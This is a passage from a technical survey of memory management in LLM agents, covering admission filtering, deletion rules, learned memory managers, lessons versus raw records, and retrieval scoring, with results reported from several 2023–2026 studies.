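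0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

The next round gives 0.65, and the rate settles at 0.60. With a perfect filter, it would stay at 0.80.

To measure this effect in the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues compared each admission rule with an error-free version. This version retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored trajectories with the true ones from the data. Any difference in success therefore had to come from the stored trajectories.

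The error-free versions were better from the start. The gap kept widening when the program stored everything or used the model filter. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent's own records gave slightly better results than the true trajectories. Ida suggests this was possible because the true trajectories came from human drivers and were not necessarily the best. In the synthetic task, where the true answers are exact, the agent's own records never did better than the true answers.

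In the same comparison, the number of records mattered little. With errors removed, the model-filtered bank did about as well as the full bank, despite being about half the size.

### Deleting by age and use

The simplest deletion rules don't require anyone to judge whether a record is right. When the memory bank is full, the program can remove the oldest record, the least recently retrieved, the least often retrieved, or one that nearly duplicates another.

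An early design combined age with use. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, built a memory for a companion chatbot. It stores dated conversations, daily summaries, an overall summary and a description of the user's personality, and it searches them by embedding. The forgetting rule comes from the 19th-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly:

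R = e^(−t/S)

Here R is how much of a memory remains, t is the time since the chatbot last recalled it, and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1. Each time the chatbot recalls the memory, S rises by 1 and t returns to zero.

*Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) turns this into a deletion rule: it measures t in days and deletes a memory when R falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a memory the chatbot never uses would last 2.3 days, and one it has used nine times would last 23 days after its last use. The system's tests did not simulate the passage of time, so they do not show whether the rule helps. Zhong and colleagues call their model "exploratory and highly simplified". They wanted forgetting to make a companion seem more natural rather than more accurate.

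The rule has a serious flaw when applied to a bank of past tasks, because it strengthens a record each time the agent uses it, whether or not the task went well. If the returns agent has a wrong record of a common kind of return, it will retrieve that record often, and the rule will keep it.

### Deleting by later results

Xiong and colleagues instead judged a record by what happened when the agent used it. Each time the agent retrieves a record, the evaluator scores the task that follows, and the program adds the score to the record's history. If a record has scores u₁ to u_f from f retrievals, the program deletes it when

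f ≥ n and (u₁ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β

For the health-records agent with the strict evaluator, n was 5 and β was 0.7. The conference version calls these later scores "free quality labels" for the stored records, although getting them takes extra work unless something already scores every task.

This rule can catch records that looked correct when the program stored them. Suppose a customer has a single payment method, and the agent refunds to "the first method in the profile". The refund is correct and passes any check. But if the agent repeats that procedure for a customer with two methods, it may refund to the wrong one. Later tasks can expose this flaw because they test the procedure on other cases, whereas the first evaluation checks only the original outcome.

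Xiong and colleagues call this problem *misaligned experience replay*. They found that the records their rule deleted were about as similar to the new tasks as the records it kept, but the agent's outputs resembled the deleted records much less. They infer that these records gave the agent little guidance, so it relied on its own reasoning.

The study compared this rule with deletion for lack of use, in which the program goes through the bank every 200 or 300 tasks and removes records it has retrieved at most once in that time. For the health-records agent, it removes only records it has not retrieved at all in that time. A combined rule deletes a record that meets either condition. The table gives the conference version's results, as Ida reports them, with the true answer as the evaluator for both admission and deletion.

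| Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.67% | 51.00% | 85.40% | 70.95% |
| Little use | 38.59% | 50.94% | 80.80% | 67.65% |
| Poor later results | 42.06% | 51.81% | 89.60% | 69.80% |
| Either | 42.34% | 49.97% | 85.50% | 66.58% |

Deleting records based on later results raised the health-records agent's accuracy by 3.4 points and the intrusion agent's by 4.2, but made little difference to the driving agent. It did not help on the synthetic task, where a record is only a number and can't contain a misleading method. The main benefit of the combined rule was smaller memory banks. In the preprint, it reduced the health-records bank from 1,012 records to 248 and the intrusion bank from 860 to 82.

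Deleting records based on later results could lower an agent's success when the evaluator was poor. In the preprint, when the model that filtered new records also scored the later results, this deletion lowered the driving agent's success rate from 37.04% to 34.02% and the intrusion agent's from 60.67% to 53.08%. The model had stored bad records and then deleted good ones.

Even accurate scores are unreliable when there are only a few of them. If a record leads to success on 80% of the tasks that use it, there is still a 26% chance that three or fewer of the first five succeed, in which case the program would delete the record. The agent also retrieves several records at once, and a failure counts against all of them. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026), which presents a memory for an agent that writes low-level code for AI chips, argues that such methods do not show which of the retrieved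 records the agent used. The paper's system traces which records informed a change to the code and credits only those.

Xiong and colleagues also tested two harder conditions. In one, they sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three groups and gave the agents one group after another, so the kind of task changed suddenly. The agents succeeded about as often as they did without these changes. On health records, the combined rule did better than deletion by later results alone, which suggests that removing unused records helps when old ones no longer fit. In the other condition, they capped the health-records bank at its initial size of 100 records and deleted the record with the lowest average score whenever a new one put the bank over the limit. The agent still did much better than with a fixed bank of the same size.

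### When the choice of rule makes no difference

Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found much smaller effects. Reddy gave an agent built on GPT-5 mini a sequence of ALFWorld tasks. After each task, the program stored a summary that included whether the agent had succeeded, and before each new task it retrieved up to five summaries.

Most of the banks held no more than 50 summaries. Reddy's own method, TraceRetain, removes records based on a score, which is a weighted sum of features such as success, age, frequency of use, redundancy and the results of later tasks. One version uses fixed weights, and another searches for good weights on 20 tasks.

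On the first run of 100 tasks, the agent solved 88 without memory and between 94 and 99 with it, depending on the retention rule. The differences between the rules were within the margin of error. The agent solved 96 tasks whether records were deleted at random or by the forgetting curve, and it solved 99 both with TraceRetain using fixed weights and with every record kept.

Reddy then added noise by having the program write three false records after each real one, so 75% of the records written were distractors. The false records described failed attempts at the same task. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved and how many of the records it retrieved came from successful attempts at closely related tasks.

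| Retention rule | Tasks solved with noise | Relevant records, clean | Relevant records, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceRetain, searched weights | 97 of 100 | 16.9% | 16.6% |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 96 | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Keep everything | 95 | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Delete the oldest | 94 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| No memory | 88 | – | – |

The rules now differed clearly in what the agent retrieved, but not in how many tasks it solved, since the range from 94 to 97 is again within the margin of error. Compared task by task with no memory, both versions of TraceRetain were significantly better, while keeping everything and deleting the oldest were not. The distractors caused harm because they had the same task descriptions as real records, so a search by similarity ranked them highly.

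The test also favored TraceRetain, as Reddy acknowledges, because TraceRetain's score penalizes failed and redundant records, and every distractor was both. A simple admission rule that rejected failed runs would have excluded all the distractors.

Two differences may explain why bad records did so much more harm in Xiong and colleagues' experiments than in Reddy's. Xiong and colleagues' health-records agent failed on 87% of tasks when it stored everything, so its memory filled with errors even without artificial noise. Reddy's agent solved an average of 97.5 out of 100 clean tasks when it kept everything, so it had few failures to store. Reddy's records also included the outcome, so the agent could see that an attempt had failed, whereas the wrong records in Xiong and colleagues' study looked just like correct ones.

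### Training a model to manage the memory

All of these rules are fixed in advance. A developer can instead train a model to decide what to store and delete. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a memory manager to choose, for each new fact from a conversation, whether to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing.

In one conversation, a user said they had adopted a dog named Buddy and later mentioned a second dog, Scout. An untrained model treated this as a contradiction and replaced its entry about Buddy with one about Scout. A model trained to manage memory updated the entry to include both dogs.

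During training, the manager chose an operation, a second model answered a question from the resulting memory, and the manager received a reward if the answer exactly matched the true one, so nobody had to label the right operation for each fact. Yan and colleagues trained the system on only 152 questions and tested it on 1,307 others from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A model judge gave it 62.74, compared with 45.68 for Mem0, a system in which an untrained model chooses among the same four operations. Much of the gain came from training the model that answers the questions, which by itself raised the score from 47.82 to 62.74.

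Huo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomMem*, trained an agent to manage its own notes during long reading and web-search tasks, rewarding it only for the final result. Training raised its average score from 50.3 to 58.8. Without training, it scored slightly below A-Mem, a hand-designed memory that scored 51.4, so letting the model choose its memory operations helped only after training. The agent's memory starts empty on every task, so the experiment does not cover what to keep for later tasks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, apply learned management to the experience an agent accumulates across tasks, where they consider fixed rules a central obstacle to learning.

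A reward given only at the end provides little information about which of many memory operations were useful. *Fine-Mem* (2026) therefore writes questions about each chunk of text and rewards the memory manager for operations that make those questions answerable. It also assigns part of the final reward to the steps that stored the evidence.

Later systems also restrict deletion in their instructions to try to prevent mistakes like the one with the two dogs. *Memory-R2* (2026) tells the manager to delete an entry only if a new fact proves it false, not because it is out of date. *MemRSI* (2026) has its manager correct a claim that was always wrong, but keep one that used to be true and add a new entry recording the change. *Uni-Mem* (2026) instead lets a new version of a fact replace the old text, which keeps the memory smaller but loses the history.

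Even an untrained memory manager may delete little. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) ran the Memory-R1 manager on 1,400 simulated conversations, using GPT-4.1 mini without Memory-R1's training. Of the manager's 65,411 operations, 89.3% made no change and 1.2% were deletions.

### When filtering is worth its cost

A filter helps most when the agent often fails. Suppose a judge admits 90% of correct results and 30% of wrong ones. If the agent is right on 30% of tasks, the share of correct records in the bank rises from 30% to

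0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%

If the agent is right on 90% of tasks, the same judge raises the share from 90% to only 96%. Judging takes at least one extra model call per task in both cases. For an agent that rarely fails, Reddy's results support a simple size limit with any deletion rule that takes little compute. Filtering is more useful when the agent makes many errors, the errors look like successes, and new tasks closely resemble old ones.

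If the agent receives reliable external feedback, such as test results, the program can use it as a label with little extra work. Otherwise, a developer can label a few hundred cases and train a judge on them. This training raised the driving agent's success by 7 points over the same model without training. Ida doubts that collecting 300 labels per task takes little work, especially where a correct answer is hard to define.

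Without reliable labels, the safest bank may be a small fixed one that a person has checked. For the driving agent, a bank like this did better than storing everything, and neither untrained judge improved on it. If the bank has to grow, the program can at least reject runs that ended in an error or never finished. It should then decide what to delete by whether records are used, rather than by a weak judge's scores. With the preprint's model filter, deleting unused records lowered each agent's performance by about 1 point or less and removed between 63% and 85% of the bank.

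Some labels also arrive late, so the program around the returns agent could hold each new record for a few weeks and add it to memory only if the customer had not complained or reopened the case. Some customers never report a mistake, so a few wrong records would still get in, but the lamp refund probably would not.

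## Keeping raw records or writing lessons from them

A raw record preserves a past case as it happened. A lesson is a statement that a model writes after reading one or more records. After reading the water-bottle case, the returns agent could write that a refund can go only to a payment method in the customer's profile. If the record takes 2,000 tokens and the lesson takes 40, the agent can read fifty lessons in the space of one record. The lesson also leaves out the bottle and the gift card, so it should still apply when a customer returns a lamp and asks for a refund to a PayPal account. But the model has to decide which details to leave out, and it can draw a wrong lesson from a correct record, so filtering records before storage does not remove the risk of wrong lessons.

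### How agents write lessons

ExpeL (2023) compares failed and successful attempts and keeps a list of rules drawn from them. As new records arrive, the model can add or edit rules and vote for or against them, and ExpeL deletes any rule that loses all its votes. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes its lessons as programs. It stores a program once a model has checked that the program completed its task, and later programs can call earlier ones. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) writes routines with placeholders for the details, such as "open the product, click the required color, click the required size, buy".

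Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025) keeps a single document of strategies and code snippets, which the model rewrites in full after every task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of this method on AppWorld that they call *context collapse*. By step 60, the document had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no memory.

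ACE updates its memory in small pieces and never has a model rewrite the whole memory. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector extracts lessons from the trajectory, and a Curator turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code adds the entries to the memory and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, one for how often the Generator found it helpful and one for how often it found it harmful.

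*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an even simpler method. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes several lessons, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the content. The program adds new lessons without changing the old ones, and retrieves the most relevant lessons for each new task.

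### The gains reported in 2025

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, ACE raised the average score on AppWorld from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector could see the true labels, and to 57.2 when it had only signals such as whether the code ran. Filling the context with worked examples from the same training tasks raised the score only to 46.0. When the agents learned during the test itself, ACE scored 59.5 and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9, but ACE's memory already held lessons from the training tasks. Starting with an empty memory, ACE scored 56.1.

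ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet could both lower accuracy when feedback was poor. On a task of labeling terms in financial documents, the model was right 70.7% of the time without memory. When it had no true labels to learn from, accuracy fell to 67.3% with ACE and 68.3% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. With true labels, accuracy rose to 76.7% and 74.2%, respectively.

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. They compared it with Synapse, which stores successful trajectories, and with Agent Workflow Memory. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

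| Model | No memory | Synapse | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54.0% to 57.4%. Synapse reached 35.4% with Flash and 53.4% with Pro.

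Part of the advantage came from learning from failures, which Synapse does not store. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The judge that sorted successes from failures was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks, but results were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate.

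### Rewriting lessons as records arrive

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether such memories stay useful as the agent keeps updating them. They compared two consolidation schedules. In *one-pass* consolidation, the model reads all the records together and writes its lessons once. In *streamed* consolidation, it updates the lessons after every record or small batch, as a deployed agent would have to.

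Their main testbed, ARC-AGI Stream, generates colored-grid puzzles by combining one of six rules for selecting objects with one of seven ways to change them. For example, a puzzle might require recoloring the objects inside a frame. The model solves each puzzle by writing a short program. Puzzles with the same selection rule form a *family*, so the researchers could check whether a lesson mixed up different families.

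They began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, and gave it the true solution to each one while it wrote its lessons. It then attempted the same 19 puzzles again. With lessons written in one pass, it solved 18. After ten rounds of streamed updates, it solved 10, or 52.6%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share that GPT-5.4 failed, but the detailed results put the share it solved at about that level.)

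The size of this fall is less certain than the gap between the schedules. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, one-pass lessons averaged 70.0%, no longer near 100%, and streamed lessons were again worse, at 55.8%. Some of the drop from 100% may be due to how the puzzles were chosen, since a model that solves a hard puzzle once may fail it the next time, with or without memory.

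A second test deals with that problem better by using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least five of ten runs.

| Memory | Average success (pass@1) | Solved at least once in ten runs (pass@10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 100% (33 of 33) |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 66.7% (22 of 33) |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 60.6% (20 of 33) |

The 100% follows from how the puzzles were selected, but the fall to 60.6% is too large to be luck. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a puzzle would fail ten independent attempts in a row only about one time in a thousand. In the first round, memory also made the agent more consistent without making it more accurate. Its average success rate hardly changed, but it now solved 22 puzzles about 83% of the time and never solved the other 11.

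In other environments, lessons helped at first and then lost their value. On ScienceWorld, the agent's score peaked after about 20 updates and had fallen by update 100, in some cases below the no-memory baseline. On WebShop, an agent succeeded on 64% of tasks with workflows drawn from 8 examples, but on 20% with workflows drawn from 128, the same as with no memory.

Zhang and colleagues also let stronger models manage their own memories. Each model ran in a general-purpose coding agent with its maximum reasoning budget and could freely inspect, revise and delete lessons. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

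| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models ended below their peak, although Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than with no memory. The peak is the best of several measurements, so chance alone would put it somewhat above the last one. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle better than its result with no memory. The 22-point drops for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to attribute to chance. The same caution about peaks applies to a comparison of seven published memory systems, in which every system fell from its peak in at least one setting.

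A longer context does not seem to be the cause. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with unrelated puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### How lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. One is wrong grouping, in which the model draws a single lesson from records that don't belong together. When the model could choose what to store, it needed 71 steps and 568 examples to cover all six families in memory. When it had to consolidate at every step, it often merged different families. One resulting lesson began with a rule about objects inside a frame and continued with instructions to match shapes across the frame and mark their centers, a combination that no puzzle used.

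Another cause is the loss of the condition that says when a lesson applies. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles ten times, updating its memory after each. After 190 updates, a single lesson remained:

1. The lesson told the agent to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it along with everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. This is right for some puzzles with frames, but the lesson did not say to check that the puzzle was one of them.
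2. The agent then received a new puzzle, in which the correct rule was to erase every object of one color. The puzzle happened to contain a frame of that color, along with some small markers of another color.
3. Without memory, GPT-5.4 worked out the rule from the examples and got all ten test grids right.
4. With the lesson in its context, it wrote a program that erased the frame and looked for objects strictly inside it. No marker passed that test, so the program returned an empty grid. It got none of the ten right.

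The examples that had led GPT-5.4 to the right rule were still in its context, but it followed the lesson instead. When the researchers ran an automatic prompt optimizer on a degraded memory, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The optimizer's best prompt instructed the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

A missing stopping condition can do similar damage. One of eight WebShop workflows had the agent keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable". Deleting only that workflow raised successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 18 to 23 for GPT-5 mini.

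The remaining cause is overfitting to a narrow stream of tasks. When the model kept updating its memory on puzzles from one family, it could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, ACE recorded the lesson that a heated mug should go straight into the cabinet, although other tasks in the game require putting heated objects on countertops, shelves and tables.

Votes did not keep ExpeL from drifting the other way, toward overly general rules. Its top rule started with 28 votes and described how to examine one object using another, such as a lamp. After 200 updates, the rule had 99 votes and was to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which an agent would do anyway. ExpeL adds a vote each time a rule is edited and keeps the old total even when the edit replaces the rule, so most of those votes were for rules that no longer existed.

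### Which part of the update does the damage

To separate the possible sources of damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and restricted what it could do at each update. The table shows accuracy on held-out puzzles after 400 updates.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| See old lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
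| See old lessons, and add or delete but not edit | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| No lessons; keep the records with their solution code | 76.6% |

Without memory, accuracy was 38.6%. Forbidding edits improved accuracy, and allowing deletion improved it further. Hiding the old lessons helped most, which suggests that the model's earlier mistakes influenced the lessons it wrote next. But at eight puzzles per update, hiding the old lessons lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because mistakes built up over fewer updates.

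The researchers attribute the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to details that the model loses when it first writes a lesson. But the records that gave 76.6% contained program code. Records in ordinary language gave 70.4%, so in this test they were about as useful as lessons that were written without sight of the old ones and never rewritten. With eight puzzles per update, however, hiding the old lessons produced nearly four times as much text, because the model could not tell what it had already written, and the memory outgrew the context.

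Larger batches also helped. When the model had to consolidate every time, its accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2% with one puzzle per update, 47.8% with eight and 59.0% with 32. A larger batch gives the model more evidence about which puzzles belong together.

Zhang and colleagues recommend letting the agent decide whether to keep a record or turn it into a lesson. Agents given that choice filled the space for records and wrote few lessons. The records accounted for nearly all the benefit, and lessons alone did no better than having no memory. The evidence that giving agents the choice works better than forcing them to consolidate is weaker. In the ten-run results after 400 steps, agents with the choice scored higher with one puzzle per update (49.0% against 43.2%) but lower with eight (39.8% against 47.8%) and with 32 (55.4% against 59.0%).

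### Raw records as a control

A method that writes lessons from records should at least work better than using the records themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting either the full set of records or the lessons in the agent's context. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the best result in each row in bold.

| Environment and model | No memory | All records | ACE, true labels | ACE, no labels | Workflows | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
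|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | **76** | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5 mini | 14 | **23** | 10 | 13 | 19 | 8 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 52 | **59** | 57 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 60 | **74** | 68 | 64 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 54 | **90** | 85 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5 mini | 52 | **81** | 56 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | **92** | 83 | 73 | 81 | 81 |

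Lessons beat the full set of records in only 3 of 28 comparisons, all on AppWorld. Qwen3.5-27B did best there using ACE with true labels, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best using ACE without labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse with the full set of records than with no memory. On ALFWorld, the full set of records beat lessons in every comparison, often by a wide margin. The AppWorld differences are mostly small, and each figure comes from 100 tasks.

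These records were not entirely raw, since a model first summarized each AppWorld trajectory in prose to save space. The comparison therefore tests whether combining many cases into general lessons helps, and provides weaker evidence on whether a model should shorten a single case.

The results seem to conflict with those of Ouyang and colleagues, whose lessons beat stored trajectories in every setting. Two design differences may explain this. ReasoningBank only appends lessons, which avoids the most damaging kind of update. It also retrieves a few relevant lessons for each task, whereas Zhang and colleagues put every entry in the context, so an overly broad lesson can mislead the agent on any task.

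### Errors that return after deletion

Suppose the returns agent writes a lesson that refunds should always go to a gift card. Over the next month, it follows the lesson for forty customers who have both a gift card and PayPal in their profiles. The shop's system accepts every refund, although many customers would have preferred PayPal. A reviewer then deletes the lesson. The next time the model writes lessons, it reads the records of forty apparently successful gift-card refunds and again concludes that refunds should go to a gift card.

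Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call it *error reproduction* when an error in one lesson is repeated in another. The faulty lesson influences the agent's actions, the program records them, and a model then writes the same error into a new lesson. Deleting the original lesson does not change those records or any lessons already written from them.

The evidence that this happens in practice is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. They then traced which lessons were in the agent's context when it produced each record. In most of the six settings, lessons written from records produced with a flagged lesson in context were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points.

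Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. If the agent retrieves a lesson mainly on hard tasks, the lesson will look harmful even if it isn't. The same is true of new lessons that the agent writes from hard tasks and later retrieves on other hard tasks. The study did not control for difficulty, report how many lessons were in each group, or check whether the new lessons contained the same errors as the old ones.

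### Lessons that last for one task

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps raw records but never stores a lesson. The agent writes guidance for the task at hand and discards it afterward. It can use past records in four ways, or *modes*. In the "none" mode, it reads the records directly. In the "imitation" mode, a model extracts patterns of action from past successes, and in the "strategic" mode it writes a higher-level plan from them. In the "corrective" mode, it reads past failures, with one success for contrast, and writes warnings. For each task, the program goes through six steps:

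1. It finds the ten most similar past tasks in a log, which lists the mode that the agent used for each task and how well it worked.
2. It scores the four modes and picks the one with the highest score.
3. It retrieves up to five records that suit the mode, such as failures for the corrective mode.
4. Unless the mode is "none", a model writes guidance from those records.
5. The agent attempts the task with the guidance, or the records themselves, in its context.
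6. The program stores the trajectory and its outcome, logs the mode and its reward, and deletes the guidance.

The score for a mode m is

U(m) = r(m) + c √(ln N / n)

Here r(m) is the average reward that m earned on the similar tasks, with more weight on closer and more recent ones. N is the number of similar tasks, n is how many of them used m, and c is a constant set to 0.5. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, minus a small penalty if the mode needed an extra model call. The second term favors modes the agent has rarely tried. During an initial period, the program rotates through the modes, and after that it picks one at random 10% of the time.

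Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented task in which the agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Of ten similar tasks, two used the corrective mode, with an average reward of 0.65. Adding the bonus of 0.5 × √(ln 10 / 2), or 0.54, gives a total of 1.19. The next best mode, strategic, scores 0.84. The corrective mode is therefore chosen, and the model reads three failures and writes three warnings: hold the object before heating it, heat it before putting it on the table, and don't search the cupboards for a microwave that is already in view. The program deletes the warnings after the task, but the trajectory they influenced stays in memory, so an error in them can still affect later tasks.

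The researchers compared this design with three others, using three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted tasks it had not seen. The table gives averages over the nine pairings of model and benchmark.

| What the agent kept | Success rate | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | – |
| Records | 53.5% | 9.5 |
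| Lessons | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Records, with temporary lessons (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% | 9.3 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. On average, stored lessons were still much better than no memory. Adding stored lessons to the records lowered success by about 4 points, while adding temporary ones raised it by 6. Writing lessons therefore seems to have helped as long as the agent did not keep them, although mode selection may also have contributed to the gain.

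A more direct test changed only whether the program discarded the guidance or stored it. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when the guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored, about the same as with no memory. On WebShop, it completed 46.3% of tasks when the guidance was discarded and 34.0% when it was stored. Storage reduced Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate less, from 96.0% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% on WebShop. These results show that storing the guidance did harm, but they don't establish the cause. The agent may have reused wrong guidance directly, without any error returning through the records.

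### The case for stored lessons

Raw records accumulate without limit. A returns agent that handles 200 cases a day at 2,000 tokens each would produce 146 million tokens a year. The agent could retrieve a few records for each case, but no model could read them all. A pattern that appears only across hundreds of cases would go unnoticed unless something summarized the records. Even Zhang and colleagues, who make the strongest case against current consolidation methods, conclude that agents will eventually need general lessons.

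Lessons did help in one of the paper's own experiments. GPT-5.4 read 768 ALFWorld records in one pass and wrote ten lessons. With these in its context, Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks, compared with 19 without memory. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, then took over the updates, and after it had rewritten the memory 200 times, Qwen3.5-27B completed only 22 tasks. By then, 21 of the 38 lessons began with an instruction to light the target with the desk lamp, which applied to 8 of the 48 tasks.

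Correct lessons can also help an agent more than incorrect ones harm it. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-Next skills that GPT-5.5 had written in matching correct and incorrect versions. On 30 AppWorld tasks, the model succeeded 23% of the time with no skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop with incorrect skills is about one task, though the test did not let their effects build up over repeated use.

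Checking lessons before storing them had mixed results. On WebShop, an agent that kept only lessons had a success rate of 38.7%, which rose to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson. But adding the lessons that passed to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. A lesson that a strong model considers sound may still be worse than guidance written for the task at hand.

If a developer wants to store lessons, these experiments favor writing them from large batches of similar cases, adding or deleting lessons instead of editing them, and stating in each one when it applies. The program should also keep the records behind each lesson so that a model can write a better one if the first proves wrong. In the gift-card case, the program would need to leave out the forty refunds that the bad lesson had influenced, which it could do only if it had logged which lessons the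 agent was reading at the time.

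## Retrieving a memory and deciding whether it applies

A stored entry can affect a task only if it reaches the context. Either the program or the agent can search for it, or the program can load the whole memory every time. Any search can miss the relevant entry. Once entries are in the context, the agent may still ignore a relevant one, or follow one that was right for an earlier task but is wrong for this one.

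### Ways of selecting entries

Loading the whole memory into the context is the simplest method, and it can't miss an entry. It suits short files, such as the index of notes that Claude Code opens at the start of a session. But a larger memory uses more tokens, and entries about one kind of task stay in the context while the agent works on other kinds.

*Similarity search* loads only the entries whose embeddings are closest to that of the current task. For two embeddings a and b, the program can measure closeness by *cosine similarity*:

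cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction, and is close to 0 when they have little in common. A high value means that the texts are about similar things, but a memory entry with a high value may still be false, out of date or irrelevant to the decision at hand.

*Generative Agents* (2023) adds two more signals. It describes a simulated village of 25 characters, each run by a language model that keeps a growing list of observations. When a character has to act, the program scores every entry on the list:

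score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scores each memory entry on recency, importance and relevance. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when it creates the entry, with brushing one's teeth at 1 and a breakup at 10. Relevance is the entry's cosine similarity to the current situation. The program rescales each signal so that the lowest entry gets 0 and the highest gets 1, adds the three, and loads as many of the top-scoring entries as fit in the model's context window. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this score.

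### A retrieval that picks the wrong entry

Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp, and the only payment method in their profile is PayPal. The returns agent has three stored entries and room in its context for one.

| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record: a lamp return, refunded to a gift card | 24 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.72 + 0.29 + 1.00 = 2.01 |
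| Rule: refund only to a method in the profile | 100 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.57 = 1.57 |
| Record: a question about a late parcel | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 |

The lamp record has a recency of 0.995²⁴, or 0.887, before rescaling. The other two entries have recencies of 0.606 and 0.995, so the lamp record's rescaled value is (0.887 − 0.606) / (0.995 − 0.606), or 0.72.

The lamp record ranks first on similarity and on the combined score, but it points to a gift card, while the rule would have led the agent to PayPal. If the program had last retrieved the rule 2 hours ago instead of 100, the rule would have scored higher, 2.53 to 1.29, even though it would have applied to the lamp equally either way. Retrieving an entry also resets the time since it was last retrieved, so the lamp record now has an advantage in the next search.

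With room for two entries, the agent would see the rule as well, but it might still copy the closely matching record (experience-following).

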